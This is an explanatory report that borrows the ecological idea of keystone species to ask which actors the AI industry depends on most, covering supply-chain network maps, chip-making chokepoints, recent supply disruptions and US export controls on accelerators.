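# Keystone roles in the AI ecosystem and what happens when they are lost

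## What a keystone role is and how its loss can spread

A keystone role in artificial intelligence (AI) is an actor or function whose loss changes the AI ecosystem far more than its share of money, staff or activity would suggest. The ecosystem consists of the firms that make chips, supply data and train models, and the testers, funders, insurers and government bodies that depend on or oversee those firms. The removal test for whether an actor is a keystone compares the ecosystem before and after the actor leaves or weakens, allowing for other causes.

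The term "keystone" and the removal test both come from ecology. Over sixty years, ecologists have learned how easily people misinterpret the effects of removing a species, and most of their lessons also apply to the AI ecosystem.

### Paine's strip of shore

In June 1963 the zoologist Robert Paine began clearing sea stars from a strip of rocky shore at Mukkaw Bay, in Washington State. The strip was about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom. The sea star, *Pisaster ochraceus*, was the top predator there and ate mussels, barnacles and other prey. Paine left the adjacent stretch alone as a control and periodically counted the species along lines laid across both.

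Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, reported that barnacles had taken 60 to 80% of the space by September. By the next June, small mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding out those barnacles. Most of the algae were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets that browsed there had moved away. The strip went from 15 species to eight, while the control looked the same as before.

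Bare rock is scarce on such a shore. Mussels are the best at taking it, and the sea stars had kept any one species from taking it all by eating the mussels. A sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it also disappeared from the strip, although *Pisaster* eats neither. They were affected only because the loss of the sea stars changed which species occupied the rock.

Predatory whelks multiplied 10- to 20-fold on the strip cleared of sea stars, but they did not replace them. The whelks probably slowed the mussels but had no apparent effect on the number of species. A whelk drills into one barnacle at a time, while a sea star can remove 20 to 60 at once.

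Retellings of the experiment give different numbers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's *Purple Sea Star* page describes a drop from 16 species to eight after one year and to one species after five years. Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology* describes the total halving within a year and eventually leaving only mussels. The 1966 paper reports a drop from 15 species to eight, and Paine warned in it that the strip had not yet stabilized.

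*Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) points out a more serious problem with Paine's count, which covers only species attached directly to the rock. A thick mussel bed also houses worms, snails, crustaceans and other animals. At nearby Tatoosh Island, the whole community includes about 45 species with sea stars present and more than 300 without them. Removing sea stars can therefore lower or raise diversity depending on which species are counted, so anyone who applies the test to an industry has to say in advance what they are measuring.

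### Importance relative to size

Paine introduced the term "keystone" in 1969, and other ecologists soon applied it to beavers, figs, termites and hummingbirds. Mills, Soule and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*, sorted the uses into five types, found the term "broadly applied, poorly defined", and recommended that ecologists drop it and instead measure how strongly species affect one another. Two of their objections matter well beyond seashore ecology. They argued that a species can be a keystone in one setting but not in another, and that losing several ordinary species together can do as much damage as losing one keystone.

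The reply came from a workshop in Hilo, Hawaii, in December 1994, which Mills himself attended. Power and Mills (1995), in *The Keystone cops meet in Hilo*, reported that participants felt the term was too entrenched and too useful to give up, and so needed a proper definition. They agreed that a keystone species is one whose effects on its community are "large, and much larger than would be expected from its abundance", so a species must meet both conditions.

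Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, then turned the definition into a measure, which they called community importance (CI). For a species that an experimenter can remove entirely, it is

CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1 / p)

Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth. tN is its value in the intact community and tD is its value after the deletion, so the square bracket gives the fraction of the trait that is lost with the species. p is the species' share of abundance before the deletion, usually measured as its share of the total living mass. A species whose effect matches its share scores 1, or −1 if the trait increases when the species is removed. A keystone species scores far above 1 in absolute value. Its total effect, given by the bracket alone, must also be large enough to detect against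 ordinary noise and to alter the system profoundly. Power and colleagues declined to set numerical thresholds for either condition because they had too little data.

For AI, p is a share of money, staff or activity. The actors and all the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented actor | Share (p) | Trait, before and after the loss | CI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that tests new models | 1% of spending | Releases checked independently: 10, then 4 | 60 | Keystone |
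| Cloud firm | 30% of computing capacity | Computing capacity: 100, then 70 | 1 | Dominant |
| Evaluator whose clients all switch to rivals at once | 1% of spending | Releases checked independently: 10, then 10 | 0 | Redundant |
| Lone bug-hunter | 0.001% of spending | Security flaws reported: 1,000, then 999 | 100 | None of these: the total effect is too small |

The evaluator in the first row scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 divided by 0.01, or 60. The cloud firm scores 0.3 divided by 0.3, or 1. Losing the cloud firm might well be the greater disaster, but it would surprise nobody, because the firm's importance is obvious from its size. Keystones are a practical worry because their importance doesn't show in their budgets or headcounts. The table includes the bug-hunter because the ratio alone can mislead, since almost anything scores high if its share is small enough.

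The score of 60 also depends on where the community's boundary is drawn. If the evaluator has 1% of all spending on AI safety but 20% of the spending on outside testing, its CI is 60 using the first share and 3 using the second. Ecologists have the same trouble deciding where a community ends. The formula is best used to make the trait, the share and the boundary explicit, not to rank real organisations precisely.

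The Hilo definition did not stop loose use of the term. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* describes a survey of 157 studies that found 230 species labeled as keystones. Bruce Menge, a former student of Paine's, told the magazine that there are no standards researchers must meet to apply the label. Halm (2024), in *Revising the Keystone Species Concept for Conservation*, would keep the term because it is useful shorthand and can no longer be withdrawn, but would not treat it as praise. Burmese pythons, which are invasive in Florida, fit the usual definitions about as well as beavers do. Likewise, calling a company a keystone makes a claim about what would follow its loss and does not imply approval of the company.

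The term "keystone" is also used loosely in business. *Transnational Corporations as 'Keystone Actors' in Marine Ecosystems* (Österblom, Jouffray and colleagues, 2015) applied it to thirteen seafood corporations that control 11 to 16% of the world's marine catch. Ten years later, the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) quoted Österblom as saying that a handful of powerful companies "dominated" the industry, which makes them sound more like what ecologists call dominant species. An actor's size and connections, including network measures of how central it is, can suggest that it is a keystone, but only its removal can confirm this.

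### Stand-ins, and how long they last

At Hilo, Menge gave three possible reasons why nothing happens when an actor disappears: the actor never had any effect, other members of its group made up for its absence, or nobody in the group had any effect to begin with. Only the second is redundancy, which means that others can take over a lost function quickly and fully. A single uneventful departure is not enough to determine which of the three reasons applies.

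The best measurements of redundancy come from the Arizona desert, where researchers have kept kangaroo rats out of plots since 1977 using fences with holes that only smaller rodents fit through. Diaz and Ernest (2022), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, calculated that from 1988 to 1997 the smaller seed-eaters took up 18% of the energy that kangaroo rats would have used. Then a pocket mouse of about the right size established itself at the site, and the figure was 58% for the next thirteen years. After 2010 it fell to 28%, as conditions had changed and the pocket mouse, though still present, no longer filled the same role.

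Kangaroo rats were dominant species rather than keystone species, since they accounted for 92% of energy use on the untouched plots in the first period. Their loss still illustrates substitution time, which is how long dependents take to replace what a lost role supplied. A competent substitute took almost twenty years to arrive, never made up for the whole loss, and later stopped filling the role even though it was still present. A claim that someone else now fills a lost role may therefore stop being true.

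An actor can also become a keystone without changing, if the others that could do its job disappear. Large fruit-eating bats are keystones on South Pacific islands where the big fruit-eating birds have died out, according to Power and colleagues, but probably not where the birds survive, because the birds can spread the same seeds. *Pisaster* has a keystone role on wave-beaten headlands in Oregon but little effect in sheltered spots sometimes only tens of metres away. By the same logic, an evaluator can become a keystone when its last competitor closes.

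### Where the comparison with nature breaks down

In March 2016 a programmer named Azer Koçulu unintentionally showed how the effects of losing one small piece of code can spread. After a dispute with a company called Kik over a package name, he withdrew all the small packages of code he had published on npm, a public registry from which other programmers' projects fetch code. One package, left-pad, was a component of Babel and other popular tools, and its removal caused thousands of breakages, as ADTmag (2016) reported. npm, the company behind the registry, noted that many of the affected projects had depended on left-pad only indirectly.

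Up to this point, the losses spread as they did on Paine's shore, only faster, but the company's response has no counterpart there. It took what it called the "unprecedented" step of restoring the package against its author's wishes, and a week after the breakages it announced new rules on withdrawals. In that announcement, npm conceded that "a single actor can wreak significant havoc across the ecosystem" and that it should already have prepared for the danger.

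People, unlike mussels, can change the rules of the system they live in. A past removal is therefore a poor guide to the next one of the same kind, because somebody may since have built a backstop, meaning a law, institution or reserve that keeps a function going when its usual provider fails. People also replace lost roles on purpose, so substitution time depends partly on their decisions. A government can fund a new testing body and a company can hire, whereas the Arizona plots had no substitute until the right species of mouse happened to arrive.

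Foresight also changes what happens when a role is lost, or might be. Customers who expect a supplier to fail will line up another beforehand, so the measured drop after the failure is small and the supplier looks less important than it was. But customers who merely fear a failure can cause one by leaving. An actor that knows others depend on it can also threaten to leave and get something in return for staying. These effects are hard to separate because there is only one AI industry, with no control to compare it against.

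### Kinds of loss and paths of spread

Paine removed the keystone species completely and knew the date. But there are at least four kinds of loss among organisations, and some are hard to detect.

Closure is the simple case, in which the actor ceases to exist or stops doing the work for everybody. Weakening leaves the actor in place with less money, staff or authority. Something similar happened to the sea stars along the Pacific coast, most of which were killed by a wasting disease in 2013. *Reduction and recovery of keystone predation pressure after disease‐related mass mortality* (Moritsch and Raimondi, 2018) found that their numbers later came back close to their old level, but their total mass stayed low. Small sea stars eat fewer mussels. Likewise, a safety team could look fully recovered on an organisation chart if the company refilled it to its old headcount with junior people who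 have no say over releases.

Capture means that the actor keeps its staff and budget but starts to serve one party at the expense of the others who rely on it, as might happen if a developer bought the firm that tests its models. It has no counterpart in the ecology. Outsiders are probably slowest to notice this kind of loss, because p in the formula stays the same while the actor gradually stops performing its function. Withdrawal, as in Koçulu's case, means that a healthy actor decides to stop supplying something it could continue to supply. Unlike most closures, it can be reversed if the actor changes its mind.

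The harm from any of these can spread in four ways. Lost supply means that dependents can no longer get chips, data, code or money, and they usually find out fast. Lost information means that people keep making decisions but with less knowledge, and the error may not surface for years. Lost restraint allows something that the role had held in check to expand, as happened at Mukkaw Bay. Lost confidence leads parties to change their behaviour because they no longer trust the arrangement, even if they never used the thing that disappeared. The npm company seems to have feared lost confidence most, since its announcement opened with the community's trust in the registry.

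Losing a single keystone role may cause harm in several ways. If the hypothetical evaluator in the table closed, six releases would go out without an independent check, and the information those checks provide would be lost. Developers who had held back risky models for fear of a bad report might release them. An insurer that had relied on the reports might then refuse cover to all developers, including those the evaluator had never tested. This would be a cascade, meaning harm that reaches parties with no direct tie to the role.

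### Five questions for any loss

The main questions about a loss are what the ecosystem lost, who depended on it, how fast somebody replaced it, what changed further away, and what else could explain the change. These are easy to answer for left-pad. The registry lost one package, which was withdrawn. Babel and other tools depended on it, and thousands of projects depended on those tools. The company replaced it by putting the same package back. Further away, the registry's rules changed for everyone who published there. Other explanations are unlikely because projects broke as soon as the package disappeared.

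Few cases are that clear, and most of the difficulty comes from the last two questions. *Keystone interdependence* (Smith, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) traces the consequences of the 2013 sea star die-off along the Monterey Peninsula in California. Mussels spread down the shore, and their cover at the monitored sites rose from about 5% to 18%. Sea otters, which live mainly in the kelp forests offshore, began to eat many more of them. The local otter count averaged 373 from 2000 to 2012 and 535 from 2014 to 2024. A loss in one habitat had apparently affected a population in the next one, in this case to its benefit, but only after a delay. The otters did not start eating mussels heavily until 2016, three years after the sea stars died, so anyone who checked for distant effects in 2014 would have found none that came through the mussels.

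A marine heatwave from 2014 to 2016 also gave the otters more food, because it reduced the kelp and so drew sea urchins, which otters eat, into the open. To separate this effect from that of the sea star die-off, Smith and colleagues reran their model of otter feeding without the increase in urchins, without the increase in mussels, and without either. Both increases had raised the otters' energy intake, the urchins first and the mussels mainly from 2016 to 2019. The loss of the sea stars was therefore a partial cause of the otters' population growth. The timing alone would have suggested that it was the whole cause, because the otter count started to climb in 2014, the year after the die-off, but the extra food at that point was still mostly urchins.

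## Which organisations the AI industry depends on most

A map of who supplies whom in the AI industry is an obvious place to look for candidates for the removal test. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides one, based on about 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dated from November 2022 to October 2026.

### A map made from public documents

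Cen and colleagues started with 36 organisations, nearly all of them companies that build or host AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face. For each one, a program searched Google month by month for words like "partnership", "investment" and "licensing" and saved the pages it found. A language model then read every page twice and recorded the parties, type and direction of each relationship it identified. This produced a network of about 9,700 actors. Cen and colleagues analysed the 4,520 that appeared in at least three records.

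The extraction seems fairly accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random relationships against the sources and found 45 correct in every detail they looked at. They could not verify four, and one had the wrong status.

The documents' omissions are probably a bigger problem. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk given while the map was being built, Cen (2025) said the team deliberately used only public data to find out what outsiders cannot learn. Confidentiality clauses in contracts hid a lot. The team also searched in English and only from San Francisco. The choice of the 36 starting organisations probably matters most, because coverage thins out with distance from the large model makers.

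### The leader changes with the measure

Centrality is a family of measures of how connected or influential an actor is in a network. Cen and colleagues used five measures to rank actors:

- Degree is the number of ties an actor has.
- Betweenness is how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others.
- PageRank is high for an actor with ties to others that themselves score highly.
- Two-hop descendants are the actors one or two steps downstream, along ties such as supply and investment.
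- SpringRank places actors on a ladder, with suppliers near the top and final buyers near the bottom.

The table gives the first four for some of the leading actors.

| Actor | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
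| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 1,660 |
| Cohere | 220 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1,090 |

Google ranks first on degree and betweenness, OpenAI on PageRank, and the chip designer Nvidia on two-hop descendants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, ranks first on SpringRank when only supply ties are counted, but it is not among the top fifteen by degree.

The last two measures are the closest to what people usually mean by dependence, but both can mislead. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, has about a sixth of Google's ties but more than 60% as many two-hop descendants, because any supplier to a well-connected company also counts that company's customers as descendants. SpringRank places GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing capacity, above the large chip company Broadcom because they mostly sell to other actors on the map and seldom buy from them. That trading pattern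 doesn't make them hard to replace.

### Concentration in chips, data and models

Cen and colleagues also measured how unevenly the ties are spread among companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and 1 if one company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every company's share of the ties. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. For example, ten equal companies have an HHI of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and 1/0.1 = 10.

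| Part of the industry | Companies | Gini | Ties held by top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |

Ties among the 740 computing and hardware companies are about as concentrated as if 18 companies held equal shares of them. Data is the least concentrated of the three parts, which suggests that a data supplier would be easier to replace than a chip supplier. This evidence is weak, because two data suppliers may supply quite different data.

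These figures count relationships without weighting them by value. OpenAI's commitment to buy an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft counts as one supply tie, and so does the use of IBM's models by a small company called three.ws. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Publicity also affects the count, because a relationship counts again each month a document mentions it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appear together in all 48 months.

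Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% fell during 2023 but trended upward over the whole period from December 2022 to June 2026. However, 1/HHI also rose, which by their definition means less concentration. Most likely, more companies now have many ties, but the number with only a few has grown faster. If so, the gap between the hubs and everyone else is widening, but the industry isn't coming to depend on fewer hubs.

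### Many ties, or no substitute

Cen and colleagues divide the network into clusters of closely connected organisations and find that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have the most neighbours outside their own clusters. They infer that the network is "sensitive to the failure of these actors", but do not simulate the removal of any actor. The inference may be true, but about 55% of all ties cross between clusters, so losing one of these organisations would leave many other ties between them.

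Their analysis also excludes competition ties, which point to possible substitutes, and ended ties, which record earlier losses. A removal test would need both, and other researchers could look for them in the public version of the dataset, which has a category for each.

A small invented network shows why substitutes matter. Six developers all buy from one labeller, a company whose workers tag training data, and each developer also has a second supplier of labels. An evaluator with no rival tests the models of two of the six. Each developer has ten customers of its own.

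| | Labeller | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 6 | 2 |
| Two-hop descendants | 66 | 22 |
| Clients with another supplier | 6 | 0 |
| Clients unserved after removal | 0 | 2 |

Losing the evaluator does more harm than losing the labeller, even though the labeller scores three times as high on both measures of centrality. If the labeller closes, its six customers move their work to their second suppliers. If the evaluator closes, both of its clients lose their only outside test, and the clients' twenty customers have to rely on models that no outsider has checked.

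This result assumes that the second suppliers can take on all the extra work. If they could take only half of it, the labeller's closure would hurt all six developers. If all six turned to the same second supplier, that company would become the one whose loss left them all without a labeller. Scale AI, a labelling company that lost customers in 2025, is a real case to compare with this invented one.

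Researchers have run this kind of test, in simulation, on a whole country. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used Hungarian tax records to reconstruct the trade among 91,595 companies and then simulated the failure of each one. In their model a manufacturer can produce only as much as its scarcest essential input allows. Lost output therefore spreads to customers, and lost orders spread to suppliers, until the network settles. The economic systemic risk index (ESRI) of company i is then

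ESRI(i) = Σ (sj / S) × (1 − hj)

where the sum runs over every company j, sj is that company's sales, S is the total sales of all companies, and hj is the fraction of company j's output that survives the failure of company i. An index of 0.23 means that the failure would affect 23% of the output of the whole network.

Thirty-two companies scored about 0.23, while 99.8% of companies scored below 0.01. Size predicted the score well for most companies but not for these 32. The largest of them were thousands of times bigger than the smallest. About a third of them were small companies that scored high only because they supplied something critical to the others. Diem and colleagues point out that a second supplier of the same input would make several of these small companies less risky.

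Like the invented network, the simulation has the weakness that its results depend heavily on assumptions about substitutes. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential, 66 companies scored about 0.42. When they treated no input as essential, the group of extreme scores disappeared. Later studies have found similarly small cores of risky companies in other countries, according to *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026). Cen and colleagues' map of AI lacks data on how much flows along each tie and how easily the recipient could get it elsewhere, which are the two things such a calculation needs most.

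Centrality is also a poor guide to keystones in simulated ecosystems. In *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks*, Berry and Widder (2014) simulated communities of microbes, deleted each species in turn and counted how many others died out. The species whose deletion did the most damage had no more direct interactions than the rest, and most of the extra damage reached species they did not directly interact with. Berry and Widder found no strong link between keystones and any of four network measures in the true interaction network.

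Networks based on which species tend to occur together gave better results. Four measures combined could distinguish keystones from other species with 85% accuracy, but in samples containing equal numbers of each. Keystones are usually rare. If 5 species in 100 were keystones and the method misclassified 15% of each group, it would flag about four keystones and 14 other species.

Centrality can therefore only suggest candidates, and it misses some keystones altogether, as it would the evaluator in the invented network.

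### When the substitute has the same flaw

A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways.

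A hospital that keeps a second company's model in reserve has some protection if its main provider shuts down, but perhaps none if somebody discovers an attack that works on both models. The number of providers can therefore be a fair guide to how well users are protected against closure, but it overstates their protection against shared faults. Repair is also hard, according to Bengio and colleagues, because fixing a model after its release disrupts its users' work, and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model supports. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that there was little research on how to predict or mitigate such single points of failure.

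### Why small safety bodies barely appear

Only 264 actors on Cen and colleagues' map have ties that concern AI safety. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have the most of these ties, and all five develop models themselves. Specialist evaluators and safety charities rank below them, if they appear at all.

The method makes this likely, because none of the 36 starting organisations is a specialist evaluator and the search terms describe business deals. An evaluator therefore turns up mainly when a document about a developer's deals mentions it. The requirement of three records then removes many of the evaluators that do turn up, because the language model reads each page twice and a tie that appears in a single document will usually produce only two records. Microbiologists face a similar problem. Keystone microbes are typically rare and have few direct interactions, but common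 statistical methods filter out rare species, as *Plant Host-Associated Mechanisms for Microbial Selection* points out.

The map can also group small public bodies under larger ones, so that they don't appear separately. In 2024 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, to test whether a model could contribute to nuclear dangers. The map shows this as a tie between Anthropic and "U.S. federal agencies". A government centre for testing AI could be missing from the map for the same reason.

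Better searches would solve only part of the problem, because much of what an evaluator supplies is information, which people can use without a contract. An insurer or legislator who relies on a published test report may have no recorded relationship with the organisation that wrote it. Other maps have no category for evaluators. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) sorts 1,246 companies in 32 economies into five layers: computing, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. None is for evaluation or safety.

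In the 2025 talk, Cen illustrated the danger of hidden dependence with a well-known cartoon. It shows all modern digital infrastructure resting on one small project that somebody in Nebraska has maintained, without thanks, since 2003. A project like that signs few deals and gets little press, so it might well have fewer than three records.

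## Advanced chips and the few firms that make them

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part of the industry on Cen and colleagues' map, but counting ties doesn't measure how long a customer would wait for a replacement. The history of AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running models, gives a rough idea of that wait. Several steps in making them are chokepoints, stages controlled by so few actors that those actors can halt or ration everything that follows.

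### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators but does not manufacture them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share at about 70%. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts it at about 90%. The gap probably comes from whether the count includes chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves.

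More companies are trying to offer substitutes in chip design than in any other step. Jon Peddie Research counted about 150 companies working on more than 200 kinds of AI chip, according to the Chinese article. But customers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on others. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes the chips for all five of the largest cloud companies, so switching designers still leaves customers dependent on the same factories.

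TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors carry that light to the silicon wafer. If ASML stopped shipping, factories would keep making chips on the machines they already own, but they could not expand much and would eventually run short of spare parts.

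TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These figures include older kinds of chip that many factories can make, so they understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. The first wafer its Arizona plant produced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

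The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add to 101%, presumably because of rounding.

None of these firms has ever disappeared, so the best guide to substitution time is how long comparable projects took.

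| Step | Comparable project | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Google's first accelerator, from the start of the project to use in data centres | 15 months |
| Lithography | ASML's EUV machines, from the first research models to mass production of chips | About 12 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona, from announcement to production | About 4½ years |
| Memory | One generation of Samsung's HBM, from finished development to Nvidia's approval | About 18 months |

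These were rich companies with experienced engineers, and TSMC was copying a process it already ran at home, so a newcomer would probably need longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

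Substitution is much faster when the substitute is already in production, as happened with HBM in 2026. SK hynix had trouble with data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Samsung had been shipping HBM4 since February. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% in the first quarter to 33% in the second, and the investment bank Bernstein estimated that it overtook SK hynix in the third. Nvidia also changed the production schedule of the accelerator that uses HBM4, so this is not a clean test of redundancy.

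### Four disruptions, and where they spread

On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that TSMC had more than 70% of its factory equipment running again within 10 hours and all of it by the end of the third day. The power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped some wafers, and Chen and Lin reported that its preliminary estimate of the loss after insurance was NT$3 billion (US$92 million), less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue. Earthquakes in early 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, according to its 2024 annual report. Neither loss appears to have held up AI developers. The 2024 earthquake was centred off the east coast and TSMC's main factories are in the west, so it showed how well they withstand shaking but not what would happen if one were destroyed.

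The Nexperia dispute did far more damage, but to carmakers rather than to AI. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and many of its products are simple parts that cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power over the company's major decisions because it feared that production and know-how would move to China. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda halted a plant in Mexico, cut output in the United States and Canada, and expected to lose about ¥150 billion in operating profit. In November China let civilian shipments resume, and on the 19th the Dutch government suspended its order, but the two halves of the company kept fighting over wafers into 2026.

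There was no visible effect on accelerator production. Nexperia is still a better example of a keystone than Nvidia or TSMC, whose importance is obvious from their size. A carmaker can't quickly replace even a cheap part, because it has to test and approve the replacement first.

The third shock, a helium shortage, might have been expected to hit AI hard, because chip factories use helium to cool wafers and have no practical substitute. About 30% of the world's supply has been cut off since the war with Iran began, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Iranian strikes damaged a gas facility in Qatar in March 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar exports. Taiwan was badly placed because it had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor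 sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

TSMC's chief financial officer said in April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’*, 2026). By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, above the top of its forecast (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026).

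So the industry apparently absorbed the loss, with a substitution time of about four months. But output could have fallen slightly without reducing sales figures, because a company can raise prices when demand exceeds supply. TSMC's chief executive had said in June that customers wanted more than the company could make (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

The recovery also left the helium supply fragile. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026). *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) points out that Asian chipmakers have replaced heavy reliance on one country with heavy reliance on another, the United States. The US government once kept a helium reserve in Texas as a backstop, but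 finished selling it in 2024. In October 2026 the US Energy Department listed helium as a critical material, and an official warned that it could become "a single point of failure", according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

AI caused the memory shortage of 2026, but others bore much of the harm. Revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 24.5% in one quarter to more than $192 billion as cloud companies kept ordering, according to *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026). *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix made an operating margin of 80% and signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers. AI companies had to pay more, but they got memory. Makers of PCs and phones were struggling to afford further increases, according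 to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). This cascade ran outwards from AI to people with no tie to its data centres, such as buyers of cheap phones.

### Cutting off supply on purpose

The longest interruption to the supply of accelerators has been a deliberate one, imposed by the US on sales to China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. The rules cover chips made in Taiwan because TSMC uses American tools and software.

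Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, so the restrictions covered both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By August the government had agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% cut.

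Policy has since tightened again. Chinese companies that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States.

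"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s.

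It is too early to judge the rule's effect on developers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence or cut access.

The earlier controls constrained Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese companies have continued to release competitive open-weight models, and nobody knows what they would have built with unlimited chips.

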